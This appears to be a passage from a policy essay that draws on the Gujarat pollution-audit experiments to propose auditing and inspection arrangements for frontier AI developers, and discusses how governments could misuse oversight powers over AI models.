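If a client is worth $500,000 in future fees and the second team rechecks one audit in five, an auditor's loss if caught has to exceed $2.5 million to deter dishonesty. A regulator can increase that loss by banning dishonest auditors, recheck more audits, or reduce the gain from pleasing the client by not letting the client choose the auditor. An experiment in India changed all three at once.

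### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires polluting factories to have an environmental audit each year. The factories used to choose and pay their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement, and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

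The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system for two years, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurements. A separate technical team then revisited a random sample of the factories and remeasured the same chimneys. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

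Auditors chosen by the factories reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the repeat visits found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors chose passing numbers rather than measuring carelessly.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution, mostly at the worst plants, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Firms that audited factories in both groups reported more honestly when the client wasn't paying, which is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered more than the auditor's character. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

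The factories mostly received the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat visits. An AI regulator that copied only the cheapest part might get weaker results.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had plenty of firms able to measure smoke, but few organisations can judge whether a frontier model could automate research. If only four were qualified and two had worked for the company, choosing at random wouldn't add much independence. Developers could still pay into a common fund, like the one that in effect paid for the factories' audits. A public body or a group of independent directors from several companies could then choose among the few qualified auditors.

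Repeat checks would suit factual questions about AI better than questions of judgment. A second team can compare the access log with the approvals, or run the same test on the same saved model, and should get nearly the same answer, but it can't remeasure whether a risk was worth taking. The most important questions about executives tend to be factual, such as whether one of them opened the weights on 3 May and who approved it. An auditor's pay could most safely depend on accuracy for questions like these.

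*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports a companion experiment in Gujarat that raised the number of official inspections at a random half of 960 plants. Inspectors visited these plants about twice as often, but pollution barely fell. Inspectors had been good at finding the worst offenders when they chose their own targets, and the extra visits mostly went to other plants. Evaluators at an AI company would likewise learn more if they were free to follow a suspicion than if they had to run a fixed list of monthly tests.

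### Misuse of oversight by government

An official who can inspect a frontier model may want to use it. A government that demands and gets exclusive access to a powerful system has the same opportunity to misuse it as a chief executive, and it also controls police and soldiers.

Governments have tried to use audits against their opponents before. In September 1972, President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax authority, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters and staff of Nixon's election rival and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. The tax authority had the legal power to investigate the people on the list, and they were protected only because the two officials refused to use it. Forethought fears that AI could remove this kind of protection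 by making the cooperation of such officials unnecessary.

In a more recent dispute, early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and argued that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. It responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Whether or not the department was right about who should make military policy, a government already has ways to punish a developer for keeping limits on its models, and power over releases would give an official another way to do so.

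Crowell & Moring reports that in June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Early examination could catch a dangerous model, or one that an executive had altered. It also gives some officials access to capabilities that the public and most of the government don't yet have. If those officials can run the model without its safeguards, somebody should log their queries, as with the company's own staff.

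The law can separate the power to inspect a model from the power to use it. Inspectors could test a model on the developer's premises without taking a copy of the weights. They could read logs and order a release to stop, but not direct the model's work or order changes to its training. For anything more, they would need a judge's approval. The developer could record every official demand and send the record to legislators from more than one party, after a delay if secrecy required it. Each of these steps would slow an honest regulator somewhat, as internal controls slow an honest chief executive.

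Having several regulators who don't answer to the same person also helps. The US president can't dismiss an official in Sacramento or Brussels, and any official who tried to misuse a model would have to deal with the other regulators. Companies dislike this because they must answer similar questions several times, sometimes with conflicting deadlines. A single federal regulator would be cheaper and might build up more expertise, but whoever controlled it would need to persuade fewer people to go along with misuse.
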